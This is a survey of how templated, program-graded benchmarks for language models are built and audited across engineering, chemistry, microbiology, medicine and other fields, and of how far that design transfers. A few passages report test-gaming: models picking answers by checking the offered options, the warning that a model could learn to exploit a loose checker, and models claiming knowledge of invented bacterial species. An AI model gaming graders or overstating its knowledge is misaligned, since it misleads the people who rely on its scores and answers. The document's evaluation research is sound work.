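Suppose that each day a firm with L workers takes in 100√L dollars and pays each worker $10. Its profit, 100√L − 10L, is highest with 25 workers, when it takes in $500, pays $250 in wages and keeps $250. In STEER-ME, the highest profit might be the answer to one question and the number of workers the answer to another. In a benchmark built like unit tests, these could be two subcomponents of one question.

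GPT-4o then rewrote each template for up to ten settings, including medicine, sports and gambling, and for five points of view, such as the first person. It had to keep the labelled fields. The rewriting sometimes changed the economics, so people read every template moved to a new setting and corrected it where necessary. The team also had a model solve filled-in questions, which exposed more mistakes in the wording. Finally, people checked 500 questions for each element. The full list has 58 elements, and the paper gives both 30 and 37 as the number that have questions.

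Of 27 models, o1-preview did best on every element. Other models often solved a simpler problem than the one asked, which would be like answering "$500" or "25" in the example above. Even GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet repeatedly miscalculated deadweight loss, the value a market loses when something like a tax prevents worthwhile trades. Some models worked backwards from the answer options. In the example, a model could put each suggested number of workers into the formula and choose the one with the best result, without knowing how to find a maximum.

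Running these models, which are now old, on 21,000 questions took $12,440 in fees and 9.81 years of GPU time, even though grading multiple-choice answers costs almost nothing.

### Engineering

*EngTrace* has 150 templates, 30 each for chemical, electrical, civil, industrial and mechanical engineering. The team collected topics from accreditation rules, examination specifications and textbooks, then used votes from three language models to pick the fundamental ones. Experts wrote every template by hand, taking constants and material properties from standard handbooks. The selection therefore reflects what engineering students learn, and partly the models' votes, more than how engineers spend their time.

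One template is a question about the average time before a pumping station fails. In some instances, three pumps work in series, so the station stops when any one of them fails. If they fail 0.5, 0.8 and 0.7 times per 1,000 hours, the rates add up to 2, and the answer is 500 hours. In other instances, two identical pumps work in parallel, and the station stops only when both have failed. If each lasts 2,000 hours on average, the first failure comes after an average of 1,000 hours. The remaining pump then lasts another 2,000 on average, under the template's assumption that pumps do not wear out, so the answer is 3,000 hours. The program chooses the arrangement at random. Of the 150 templates, 92 need more than one line of reasoning across their instances.

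#### Certifying the templates

Each template had to pass three checks. First, a program ran it with 500 seeds to check that rerunning a seed gave the same instance and that every printed result followed from the numbers printed beside it. All 150 templates passed. This check would not detect a wrong formula if the result was calculated correctly from it.

Next, three language models read each template's code and three of its instances. They passed 126 templates and flagged 24. The team investigated 45 of the models' claims and found that 34 were right. After the team revised the flagged templates, 147 passed.

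Finally, three experts in each branch reviewed its 30 templates, mixed with four in which the team had planted a wrong constant, unit conversion, sign or printed result. The experts knew the set included faulty templates but not which ones. They had to solve one instance of each template by hand before seeing the solution.

Each of the 15 experts rejected all four templates with planted mistakes in their branch. Of the 510 hand solutions, 504 gave a number that could be compared with the template's answer, and 459 of those agreed with it to within 1%. Of the 45 disagreements, 44 led the expert to reject the template. Many of the disagreements probably came from the planted mistakes, since 60 of the hand solutions were for faulty templates.

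The experts also found problems that nobody had planted. Of the 150 real templates, 22 were rejected by at least one expert and 15 by a majority. Screening by the language models had passed all 15, so it was useful for finding some mistakes but could not replace the experts.

The experts in civil and industrial engineering approved every real template, while those in chemical engineering rejected 9 and those in mechanical engineering rejected 10. The civil and industrial templates may have been better. Their reviewers did catch every planted mistake, but those mistakes were all wrong numbers, so catching them does not show whether a reviewer would notice a missing assumption or an unrealistic situation.

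The team needed six rounds to get unanimous approval for every template. In the fifth round, an expert objected to a question about compressing organic compounds at temperatures where they would decompose, an error similar to the impossible patient. The experts solved 606 instances by hand over the six rounds. At 15 minutes each, this would have taken about 150 hours, in addition to the time spent writing the templates.

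#### A private seed that others can check later

The evaluation uses 15 instances of each template. The team kept the seed private but published a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the seed and of every instance. Once the team releases the seed, anyone can regenerate the questions and check them against the hashes.

#### How the checker grades

EngTrace's checker compares the numbers in a response's final answer with those in the template's solution. Its verdicts matched experts' on 93% of 300 responses. Agreement was lowest on questions with several answers, which a benchmark with subcomponents depends on.

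The rules are loose in two ways. Any number in the final answer can match any required value, and a number can be off by a factor such as 60 or 1,000, whatever unit the model wrote. On the infusion question, such a checker would accept a response that swapped the two doses or gave 50 mg/min instead of 50 mg/h. When the team also scored the responses with stricter rules for units and signs, no model's score changed by more than 0.8 points, so the looseness made little difference to these models. A model trained against the checker could still learn to exploit it.

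The checker also counts how many of the template's intermediate values the response contains, and recalculates any arithmetic it can parse. The table shows some of the results for the eleven models, in percent.

| Model | Final-answer score | Templates with all 15 instances right | Correct answers with a flagged calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 98.8 | 90.0 | 0.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.7 | 86.7 | 14.3 |
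| Kimi K3 | 98.0 | 83.3 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 96.9 | 72.0 | 7.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 89.9 | 51.3 | 23.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 80.8 | 31.3 | 14.7 |

Final-answer scores are close to saturation and barely separate the best models. Consistency across instances of the same template separates the models better. GPT-5.4 mini scores only 2 points lower than DeepSeek, but it gets every instance right on 72% of the templates, compared with 90% for DeepSeek. Measuring this requires more than one instance per template.

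The flagged calculations are usually small errors, such as 0.95300 where the right result is 0.95263. Experts confirmed 171 of the 189 flags they ruled on. The last column is a poor ranking of how carefully the models calculate, because models that show more arithmetic give the checker more to flag. Qwen's responses contain about three times as many readable calculations as DeepSeek's.

Checking the numbers in a response cannot detect a wrong explanation if the numbers are right. The team inserted 60 misstated rules into responses with correct answers. The programmed checks caught none of them, and each of four model graders caught at most a third.

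GLM-5.3 ranked seventh because 99 of its responses reached the maximum length without giving an answer. It ranks first when only responses with an answer are counted.

Three experts also read 137 wrong answers from four models. Most errors were in calculation, and mistakes about the engineering itself were more common on the harder problems. Wrong answers from the four weakest models still contained about half of the correct intermediate values, so scoring them as zero would hide information useful to a developer.

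### Chemistry

In *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models*, Runcie, Deane and Imrie (2025) tested whether models understand molecules. Their benchmark, ChemIQ, has 816 program-generated questions in eight categories. The questions give molecules in SMILES notation, and most of the molecules come from a database of drug-like compounds.

Software can read many of the answers directly from a molecule's structure. For example, ethanol (CCO) has two carbon atoms and no rings, and the shortest path from the first carbon to the oxygen crosses two bonds. Other questions require the model to give the product of a reaction, predict a property from data on seven similar molecules, or work out a structure from simulated measurements. For the reaction questions, the team chose nine common reactions with unambiguous products.

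One category of ChemIQ questions asks for a molecule's systematic name. Earlier benchmarks compared the model's answer with the name in a database, which rejects other names that identify the same molecule. ChemIQ uses a program to convert the model's name back into a structure, and accepts the name if the structure is right. This avoids many false rejections, but also accepts names that break the official rules about which part of a molecule to name first. That is appropriate for testing whether the model understands the structure, but a test of naming conventions would need a stricter check.

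SMILES also provides a natural invariance test. CCO and OCC are both ethanol, written from opposite ends, so replacing one with the other should not change the answer to any question about the molecule. Runcie and colleagues found that models did much worse at finding the shortest path when the SMILES listed the atoms in an unusual order, so their scores partly measure how well they read the notation. ChemInsight's scores for writing SMILES point to a similar difficulty.

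In 2025, models that reason before answering got 50–57% of the questions right at their highest settings, while other models got 3–7%. On the carbon-counting questions, GPT-4o scored 4% and o3-mini scored 70–92%, depending on how long it reasoned. Counting rings was easier, perhaps because no molecule had more than six, so a guess was more likely to be right. Because programs generate all the questions, the team can produce larger molecules or new instances as models improve.

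### Microbiology

*Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* (Münch, Safaei and colleagues, 2026), from the Helmholtz Centre for Infection Research in Germany, tests what models know about bacteria. Its main template has one slot, for the species name. The model has to return 13 traits in one structured answer, which are listed on MicrobeLLM, the site that publishes the templates. They include cell shape and whether the species moves, forms spores or causes disease in animals.

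Each trait has a short list of allowed values. The checker converts common variants to these values, for example "rod-shaped" to "bacillus" and "motile" to "TRUE". Ten of the 13 traits count towards the published scores. With one response for each of the 3,884 well-studied species, a model can give up to 38,840 gradable answers in only 3,884 responses.

The correct answers come from a database rather than a formula, so the template can have only as many instances as there are species with known traits. Changing the species name also cannot separate knowledge from memorisation, because the benchmark tests recall of facts, and a model cannot work out most of these traits from a name.

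The models' average balanced accuracy ranged from 89.8% for spore formation to 53.0% (little better than guessing) for biofilm formation, the ability of bacteria to grow in a slimy layer on a surface. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 77% across the traits.

The choice of allowed values can distort a score. GPT-4.1-nano scored highest on cell shape (91.7%), mainly because it labeled *Streptomyces* "tail" while most other models chose "bacillus". *Streptomyces* grows in branching threads, which none of the four options describes well. The high score may therefore reflect a match with the database's vocabulary more than better knowledge of bacteria.

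The list for hemolysis, the destruction of red blood cells, is more clearly flawed because it offers both "gamma" and "non-hemolytic", which mean the same thing, so a correct answer could be marked wrong. The duplicate did not affect the results of Münch and colleagues, who left hemolysis out of the ten traits they scored because too few species had labels.

The template requires a value for every trait, even if the model knows nothing about the species. A separate template asks how much the model knows and allows "NA". To test this second template, the team invented 200 species names, such as *Solispira lumina*, for which "NA" is certainly right. The 57 models claimed to know between 0.5% (GPT-5-nano) and 92% (a small Llama model) of the invented species.

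The models' ratings of their own knowledge were also useful for real species. Accuracy averaged 79.7% where a model rated its knowledge as extensive and 72.6% where it rated it as limited. A user could accept the confident answers and send the others to a microbiologist, but about one in five of the confident answers would be wrong, which is a high error rate for a database.

### Medicine

Doctors often use calculators that turn facts about a patient into a number. CURB-65, for example, measures how severe a case of pneumonia is. It gives one point each for confusion, high blood urea, fast breathing, low blood pressure and an age of 65 or over. *MedCalc-Bench* (Khandekar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark built from 55 such calculators. Each of its 1,047 test questions gives the model a patient note and asks for one calculator's result.

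The calculators in MedCalc-Bench work like the reference solutions in a template, but most of their inputs come from existing patient notes instead of a program. For 34 calculators, GPT-3.5 selected suitable notes, GPT-4 extracted the values, and medical professionals checked and corrected them. For 10 others, the team generated the notes from templates, and clinicians wrote the notes for the remaining 11.

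The checker accepts results within 5% for most formulas and requires an exact match for dates and scores like CURB-65. The best model in 2024, GPT-4, reached 50.9% when the prompt included a worked example.

#### The first audit

In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) checked the answers in three stages. First, Gemini 2.5 Pro reviewed each answer five times with web access. It marked 279 of the 1,047 answers wrong in at least four of the five reviews.

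In the second stage, Gemini worked out each result from the note alone, without seeing the original answer. In 887 cases, enough of its five attempts agreed. In 220 of these, the new result differed from the original by more than 5%, and in another 66, Gemini found that the question had no valid answer. These 286 cases make up 27.3% of the test.

Physicians then calculated 50 of the most disputed results themselves, usually without seeing either answer. They agreed with the new answer in 37 cases and with the original in 10, so some of the original answers in the 27.3% may be right. But the 160 cases on which Gemini's attempts did not agree are probably harder than average and may contain further errors.

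The audit found three main causes:

- **Wrong values.** In one case, GPT-4 apparently confused albumin with haemoglobin and extracted a value that is physically impossible.
- **Wrong calculations.** The code for the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures how conscious a patient is, counted one value twice.
- **Questions that do not fit the patient.** One asked for a correction that applies to high blood sugar, but the patient's blood sugar was low.

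A template that generates its own notes avoids the first problem, and good constraints prevent the third. The second problem can occur in any benchmark with a reference solution.

Ye and colleagues graded four leading models against both the original and the corrected answers for the same 887 cases. The models scored between 62.5% and 69.4% against the original answers, and 16 to 23 points higher against the corrected ones. The true difference may be somewhat smaller, because Gemini produced most of the corrections and the models could share some of its mistakes.

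The team also trained two copies of a small model, the first rewarded for matching the original answers and the second for matching Gemini's new ones. On the 50 cases whose answers physicians had calculated, the first copy scored 38.4% and the second 51.9%. These were the most disputed cases, so the gap is larger than it would be on typical ones. On other medical tests, the gap was about one point.

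#### Errors in the calculators

In *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, Krohn-Grimberghe (2026) compared the code for all 55 calculators with the medical sources and reported over 20 errors. The table lists four of them.

| Calculator | Error | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Charlson index (other illnesses) | Misspelled "liver_disease" as "liver_diease" | No patient got points for liver disease |
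| CKD-EPI (kidney function) | Used 0.7 instead of 0.9 in the formula for men | Wrong results for men |
| Child-Pugh (liver function) | Swapped two digits in the molecular weight of bilirubin | Unit conversion about 6% off |
| Opioid dose | Used 0.13 instead of 2.4 for fentanyl patches | Dose equivalent about 18 times too low |

Testing each calculator on a few patients with known results could have caught these errors. For example, checking the score of one patient with liver disease would expose a misspelling that removes all the points for that condition.

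Corrections to an answer key also need checking, and one of these looks doubtful. It raises the CURB-65 threshold for urea nitrogen from above 19 to above 20 mg/dL. The original medical rule is a urea level above 7 mmol/L, which is equivalent to about 19.6 mg/dL of urea nitrogen. A patient with exactly 20 mg/dL should therefore get the point, but would not under the corrected code.

#### What the score measured

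Krohn-Grimberghe also gave the models the formula or scoring rule with each question, because doctors normally look these up. GLM-4.6V's score rose from 51.9% to 81.5%, and GLM-4.7's rose from 36.0% to 85.5% on a quarter of the questions. GPT-5.2, with search and tools, then solved 140 of the 198 cases that GLM-4.6V still got wrong with its best prompt. If GPT-5.2 also solved every case that GLM-4.6V got right, it would score at least 94.7%.

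Much of the original difficulty therefore came from remembering formulas. Some came from not knowing which formula the answer key used, because several calculators have more than one valid version. Supplying the rule solves both problems, so poor memory doesn't explain all of the 30-point gain. In EngTrace, by contrast, supplying the equations raised gpt-oss-20b's score by 6.8 points but made little difference to Claude Sonnet 5 or GPT-5.4 mini.

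Krohn-Grimberghe recommends always supplying the rule and grading the extracted values separately from the final result, which would give MedCalc-Bench graded subcomponents. *From Scores to Steps* (2025) had already graded the choice of formula, the extracted values and the arithmetic separately. GPT-4o's score in that study fell from 62.7% to 43.6% under this stricter grading, according to Krohn-Grimberghe's list of published results, which means that many of its correct final results followed a faulty step.

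#### Repairing the benchmark

*From Scores to Steps* made the simplest repair, removing 108 of 1,048 cases and keeping 940 after a clinician had reviewed every questionable one. The removed cases were about 10% of the total, far below the 27% in Ye and colleagues' audit, so the number of errors found clearly depends on how an audit looks for them. Ye and colleagues instead replaced wrong answers and kept the unanswerable questions, with "N/A" as the right response. Keeping them is useful because a doctor would want a model to notice when a calculator does not apply.

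The benchmark's developers have also released corrected versions. *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (2026) uses a corrected version because of the audits, and uses the same one throughout. Scores from different versions are not comparable, because both the questions and the answers have changed.

### Formal ontologies

Researchers in some sciences have already defined their concepts in a form that a computer can reason about. An ontology is a collection of such definitions. One ontology for materials science defines a grain boundary as having exactly two members, each a crystal with some angle of misalignment. A program called a reasoner can work out which other statements follow from the definitions.

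*Ontology-Grounded, Reasoner-Verified Benchmarks for Evaluating LLM Reasoning in Scientific AI* (Vaidya, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) generates multiple-choice questions from ontologies. The correct option is a definition from the ontology. A program creates the wrong options by changing one part of that definition, for example by replacing "exactly two" with "exactly three", or "crystal" with "alloy crystal". An automated reasoner then checks how each altered definition relates to the original and discards any that would also be correct.

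Some of the remaining options are true but too general. For instance, replacing "exactly two" with "some" gives a statement that is true of every grain boundary and wrong only as a definition. The question therefore has to be worded as a request for the most precise description. If it were worded as "Which statement is true?", it would have two right answers, even though the reasoner worked correctly.

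The reasoner also checks only the formal version of each option. A program then turns this into awkward English, and a language model makes it more readable. The reasoner does not catch changes of meaning introduced in these later steps. Model graders rated the questions' readability at 4.02 out of 5 for a small teaching ontology about pizza, 4.36 for materials science and 3.36 for diseases. The disease questions in particular would benefit from a human check.

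This method requires little new work from experts, because they have already written the ontology. The three ontologies produced 112, 2,491 and 15,216 questions. Vaidya and colleagues report that an earlier set of 1,435 hand-written logic problems took about 980 hours of expert work, or 41 minutes each. Six models scored between 41.1% and 76.8% on the new questions, where guessing would give 25%. Any error in the ontology would carry over into the benchmark, because the reasoner takes the definitions as true.

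### What a report from one field can establish

Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Bench*, recommend objective and reproducible scoring for benchmarks in biosecurity too, the field concerned with preventing the misuse of biology. They prefer to have a program, rather than a human or a model, check what an AI agent has produced. Reproducible scoring can still be wrong, as in MedCalc-Bench, whose code left out the points for liver disease every time it ran.

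A report on a working benchmark shows that one can be built in its field. EngTrace also gives a good idea of how much checking is needed when the templates come from experts. Such reports are weaker evidence about the field as a whole, because readers seldom learn which topics the authors tried and abandoned.

The scores are even weaker evidence of whether a model can do an expert's job. EngTrace describes its problems as examination-style, because a program must be able to calculate the full solution, and states that its results do not support using the models in safety-critical engineering. A practising engineer also has to decide which problem needs solving, find missing data and notice when a drawing is wrong. On MedCalc-Bench, GLM-4.6V did fairly well when it had the formula, which any doctor could look up, but was mediocre at the same calculations without it.

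Testing whether a benchmark score predicts how well a model does expert work requires a separate study. Several models would carry out real assignments, and experts would grade the results without knowing which model produced them. If the models that did best on the benchmark also did best on the assignments, the score would be useful for choosing a model for that work.

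## Where the design should carry over, and where it should not

*Natural Language Processing* makes the boldest claim that the design transfers. The teaching text calls its approach "fully transferable to any area that possesses clear evaluation criteria". A good argument for this is that in many fields, examination boards, professional bodies and legislators have already written down what counts as a good answer, so the author of a benchmark only has to turn those rules into code. The book's main example is a Russian school examination with official marking rules. It also mentions clinical protocols and the Civil Code, where an answer has to cite the right article.

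### What "clear" has to mean

Some marking rules that are clear to a teacher are of little use to a program. In one of the book's examples, an essay must contain a thesis, an argument and an example. Teachers can recognise an argument, but a program can only look for signs of one, such as the word "because". The book therefore combines three imperfect methods for marking long answers: a search for the required elements, a measure of similarity to a model answer, and a classifier trained on marked answers. Students have to study the cases where the three disagree. Even rules for numbers need care. The book suggests accepting a mathematics answer within 1 of the reference, which would pass both 2 and 4 when the right answer is 3.

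This approach is looser than a template with a reference solution, so it transfers more easily. For a template, criteria are clear only if a program can work out the right answer to every instance, including instances that nobody has read. That requires five things:

- A program can compute the right answer or look it up.
- Experts working independently reach the same answer.
- The work has intermediate results that a program can check.
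- New values give a new problem of the same kind.
- The rules change slowly enough for someone to keep the reference solution up to date.

The infusion question meets all five conditions. Most professional work meets some of them. The table illustrates this with rough judgements about four tasks from different fields.

| Condition | Tax calculation | Structural load check | Differential diagnosis | Legal brief |
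|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computable answer | Yes, once someone has classified the facts | Yes | Only where a record confirms the disease | No |
| Expert agreement | High for routine cases | High if the question states the limits | Partial | Low |
| Checkable steps | Yes | Yes | Some | Citations and deadlines |
| New values, same problem | Yes | Usually | Seldom | Seldom |
| Stable rules | No, rates change often | Yes, for years at a time | Mostly | No, courts keep adding rulings |

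### Four tasks compared

Suppose a country taxes nothing on the first 10,000 of income, 20% on the next 40,000 and 40% on the rest. Someone with an income of 62,000 owes 8,000 + 4,800 = 12,800. The tax in each band can be a subcomponent, and changing the income gives a new problem. When the rates change, someone has to update the reference solution. The author can avoid this by stating the rates in the question, but then the question no longer tests whether the model knows the law.

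The formula also leaves out the hardest part of the work, which is deciding whether an expense is deductible. If this taxpayer spent 5,000 on a home office, the tax would be 10,800 with the deduction and 12,800 without it. A program can calculate both figures, but clients pay a tax adviser largely to decide which one applies.

The load check suits a template better. A steel beam that rests on a support at each end, spans L = 6 m and carries w = 10 kN per metre has a maximum bending moment of wL²/8 = 45 kN·m. Dividing this by the section modulus, which measures how well the beam's shape resists bending, gives the stress. With a modulus of 300 cm³, the stress is 150 MPa, which is within a limit of 165 MPa. Increasing the span to 7 m raises the stress to 204 MPa, and the beam fails the check.

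Engineers also limit how far a beam may sag. If this one is 240 mm deep, it sags by about 22 mm over its 6 m span. That is within a limit of 1/250 of the span (24 mm) but exceeds one of 1/360 (about 17 mm). Engineers use both, depending on what the beam supports, so the question has to state which one applies.

A differential diagnosis is a list of the diseases that could explain a patient's symptoms, usually in order of likelihood. Some case records contain a confirmed diagnosis to compare with the list, but doctors may reasonably order the list differently, since one may put a more dangerous disease ahead of a more likely one. Changing the values in a question also changes the problem. A 25-year-old athlete and a 70-year-old smoker with chest pain need different lists, so an author who makes age a slot in the template needs a reference solution that is in effect a diagnostic program.

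Calculating the probability of a disease from a test result is one part of diagnosis that does suit a question template. If 10% of a group of patients have a disease, and a test detects 90% of cases but flags 20% of people without it, a positive result raises a patient's probability of having the disease to 0.09/(0.09 + 0.18), or one third. The template can use any three percentages.

A legal brief is a written argument meant to persuade a court. Two good briefs on the same facts may rely on different grounds, so there is no single correct answer for a program to compute. A program can check that the cited cases exist, the quotations match and the filing is on time. Those checks would catch invented cases, a serious fault, but a brief could pass them all and still argue badly. Changing one date in a template can also change the task. For example, if the law allows three years to sue, moving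 the injury to four years ago means the brief has to argue for an exception.

How far the design transfers to medicine or law therefore depends on how much of the work consists of calculations that suit a template. Hospitals and law firms both do some of these, but much of their other work consists of deciding what to do. *DAYJOB*, a set of AI agent tests from the commercial supplier Surge AI, has a healthcare part in which the agent has to work out what to do for itself. The leading model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 48.3%.

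### How often experts agree

Wang, Jung and colleagues (2026) point out in *ProfBench* that tests are often limited to mathematics, programming and short questions because answers to other kinds of question are hard to verify. Tests of other professional work usually rely on experts' judgement, and several teams have measured how much those experts agree.

The usual measure is kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

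κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement).

If two graders each pass 70% of the answers and give the same verdict on 80%, chance alone would make them agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58), or about 0.52, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

In *PRBench* (2025), pairs of experts in law or finance judged whether models' responses to 101 tasks met each criterion in a rubric. In *RECITE* (2026), ten experts rated, from 0 to 4, how well models had revised the rules on who may join a clinical trial. *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024) compared the overall preferences of dietitians and mental health specialists with those of a model grader.

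| Work graded | Measure | Experts with each other | Experts with a model grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law and finance | Kappa | 0.59 | 0.54–0.61 |
| Clinical trial rules | Weighted kappa | 0.53–0.82 | 0.69 |
| Dietetics | Same preference | 75% | 64% |
| Mental health | Same preference | 72% | 60% |

If two dietitians prefer the same answer 75% of the time, an answer key written by one would mark the other wrong about a quarter of the time. A program can apply that key consistently, but the score then measures agreement with the dietitian who wrote it.

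Pass-or-fail grading may make this worse, because it cannot record that an answer was partly right. When *RECITE* reduced its five-point scale to acceptable or unacceptable, kappa between the model grader and the experts fell from 0.69 to 0.29. Part of the fall comes from the measure, since the weighted kappa used for the five-point scale gives credit for near misses, and the 0.29 figure varied widely.

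Graders may disagree even in a field that has right answers, because the criteria are vague or because one of them overlooks something in a long document. Annotators agreed on 90.4% of the yes-or-no items in RuVerBench, whose developers had removed the ambiguous criteria. An author can therefore raise agreement by rewriting the rubric, though removing every disputed criterion may also remove the parts of the job that need the most judgement.

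Long tasks also give less repeatable results. In *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), GLM 5.2 made two separate attempts at each of 220 tasks, and a model grader judged whether each attempt was at least as good as another piece of work or worse. The two verdicts matched on 77.7% of the tasks. Some of the mismatches reflect real differences between the attempts. In a blind review of 32 comparisons, experts agreed with the grader on 23.

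### Grading whole documents

*ExpertLongBench* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tests the kind of work that templates leave out. It has 1,050 samples across 11 tasks in 9 fields, and the answers can exceed 5,000 tokens. One task is to summarise a civil rights lawsuit from its complaints, motions and rulings.

Experts wrote or approved a checklist for each task. A model extracts what the response says about each item, does the same for a reference document, and compares the two item by item. The F1 score is high only if the response covers most of the required points and most of what it includes is correct. The best of 15 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 33.4 out of 100. Newer models would presumably do better.

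The responses often contained something for each item on the checklist, but it was often wrong. In summaries of companies' environmental and social reports, responses that covered more items tended to have lower F1 scores. This is a problem for the essay grader in *Natural Language Processing*, since a search for required elements would pass many of these responses. The book's other two methods might catch some of them.

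The evidence on graders is less complete. Ruan and colleagues measured how closely open models' grades matched GPT-4o's, which they used as the standard. The correlation was 0.65 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.80 for Mistral Nemo, and a majority vote of these two with a third model reached 0.82. This suggests that an open model could replace GPT-4o as the grader, but it doesn't show that either model's grades would match a lawyer's. The correlations were lowest on two legal tasks, which were also among the hardest for the models.

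Even here, the team chose tasks on which several annotators could reasonably agree. For the lawsuit summaries, they started with 1,393 cases, kept 454 difficult ones, and then picked 100 whose long expert summaries covered the checklist best. Some of the other expert summaries covered less of it, even though trained lawyers and law students wrote them and a second expert reviewed them. A competent lawyer could lose marks for leaving out something that did not seem important in that case.

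Each new sample also needs documents from another lawsuit, which a program cannot generate, and another expert reference. The checklist can be reused.

### Why the UK AI Security Institute added long-form tasks

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, already used short questions with automatic grading. In *Long-Form Tasks*, Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink explain why the institute wanted more than these. Their report predates February 2025, when the institute changed its name from the AI Safety Institute.

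The institute wanted to know whether a model could help someone carry out scientific work. Short questions test knowledge, but a useful assistant also has to plan a long procedure with the steps in the right order. Experts invent most benchmark questions, and a real user might never need the answers. A single score for all of biology can also hide a model's strength in one narrow area, which matters to an institute looking for dangerous abilities.

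A better test is a human uplift study, in which one group of people works with a model, another has only the internet, and researchers compare the results. These studies are expensive and too slow to keep up with new models. A long-form task is a cheaper substitute. The model writes detailed instructions for reaching a goal, usually more than 3,000 tokens, compared with about 300 for a short question. An expert would need several hours to write a perfect answer.

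A model grader scores the instructions from 0 to 10 for how likely they are to work. Each level includes all the requirements of the levels below it, and the grader stops at the first level the instructions fail to meet. A score below 5 means something essential is missing. Since one omission can hold otherwise excellent instructions at 2, the grader also gives partial credit for each requirement separately. It repeats the process ten times and reports the median.

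In the published example, the model explains how to make a petunia resistant to a weedkiller without letting the new gene spread through pollen. The grader rated 86% of o1-preview's plans as feasible, meaning 5 or higher. Experts then regraded a small sample of plans from various models that the grader had called feasible, and lowered more than 70% of the scores. Many of these plans failed to name the DNA carrier they used, which the rubric required. The experts followed the same rubric, so the scores fell mostly because the grader had been lenient, not because the experts disagreed with it about biology. They regraded only plans that had passed, so the check could not measure how many good plans the grader had failed.

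Pencharz and colleagues had to revise the rubric and grading prompt several times before the scores correlated strongly with those of experts, and little of that work carried over to the next task. The rubric has to list every valid approach, because the grader marks down sound methods that aren't listed. Nobody knew, either, whether a good written plan predicted success in a laboratory, where people learn by trial and error. Long-form tasks cover more of the job than templates do, but they take much more work to set up and their scores are somewhat less reliable.

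### Does the test measure what it claims to?

Researchers call this question construct validity. *Validity*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, stresses that validity depends on how a score is interpreted, not just on the test. It describes a coding benchmark whose rankings barely change between runs. If the benchmark's questions come from a tutorial site that the best models have memorised, the scores are reproducible but don't support the conclusion that these models can code.

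Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed how well benchmarks deal with this problem. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published up to 2024. A keyword search left 2,189, and GPT-4o mini reduced these to 522. Twenty-nine experts then selected 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark, and recorded how each benchmark defined, tested and scored its subject.

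Nearly every paper had a weakness. About a fifth did not define what they were measuring, and almost half of the definitions in the others were open to dispute. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. At least 27% took some of their questions from whatever material was easily available. Only 16% reported uncertainty or used statistical tests to compare models, and just over half gave any evidence that the benchmark was valid.

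These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers read each of 46 papers, and their agreement across the questions averaged a kappa of 0.52. The review also left out benchmarks published in specialist journals and those that companies released without a conference paper.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. The table sets out how the template design affects each one.

| Recommendation | Effect of using templates |
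|---|---|
| Define what the benchmark measures | Helps with each answer, but not with defining the whole field |
| Measure only that | Subcomponents separate skills, but strict answer formats add another skill |
| Choose representative tasks | Usually makes this harder |
| Explain the limits of reused material | Little effect |
| Prepare for contamination | Fresh values defeat memorised answers, but not memorised procedures |
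| Use statistics | Easy to rerun, but many instances can make the error look too small |
| Analyse the errors | Helps, because the parts show where a model went wrong |
| Justify the benchmark's validity | No effect |

The worst problem is that templated questions may not be representative of the subject. An author can easily vary the drug clearance in an infusion question, but not a patient's unclear account of which medicines they take. A pharmacology suite will therefore tend to have many questions about doses and few about taking a history. Generating more instances from the same templates does not widen its coverage.

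The values can be unrepresentative too. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics competition that bans calculators and so uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A benchmark that reuses those questions gives little evidence of how a model handles larger numbers. Templates can fix this if the author draws the values from real cases, but not if the author picks them to keep the answers tidy, as in the remora question.

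### When the format matters more than the subject

A shared answer format can also make two tests look as if they measure the same thing. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. If "reasoning" and "knowledge" are separate abilities, two reasoning benchmarks should rank the models more alike than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do, but often they didn't. In some cases, benchmarks that shared a design feature, such as the scoring format, agreed more closely than benchmarks meant to measure the same concept.

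One social bias benchmark ranked models more like the reasoning tests did than like the other bias tests did. A developer who reported only that score might be showing that a model reasons well rather than that it treats people fairly.

This matters for templates because most of them require exact values in a fixed format. A tax suite and an engineering suite could rank models alike because both reward careful arithmetic and following formatting instructions, so their agreement would not show that either measures expertise in its field. A better check is to test the same knowledge in another form. After the infusion questions, for example, a pharmacologist could ask the models to explain in words why a patient with kidney disease needs a slower drip but the same loading dose, and grade the explanations. If the rankings differ greatly, the format probably accounts for some of the original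 score.

Desai and colleagues left out benchmarks that need human graders or more than one exchange with the model. Their results therefore cannot show how well automatically graded tests agree with experts' judgements of longer work.

### The case for a narrow measure

Defenders of the design can accept most of this. A test of infusion calculations can be useful without measuring medical skill. Bean and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. They call it generally valid for measuring performance on school mathematics, although they think contamination has probably raised scores over time and would have liked an analysis of the errors. They also ask for more clarity when people treat the score as a measure of logical reasoning.

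A narrow test is especially useful when a model fails it. A model that gets one in five infusion rates wrong should not calculate them unsupervised, however well it writes about pharmacology. Grading long documents leniently is a poor way to find such errors. Passing a narrow test proves less, but it still gives a hospital that needs that exact calculation information that a broad medical score would not.

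This defence is weakest after publication. Stanford AIMS Lab warns that people use rankings to justify purchases, advertising and policy well beyond what the scores support, and that developers train models to do well on popular tests. Leaderboards show scores without the limitations stated in the paper, so the benchmark's name and the reported score have to specify what was tested. For example, "All four parts right on 92% of infusion questions" is harder to misread than "92% in clinical pharmacology".

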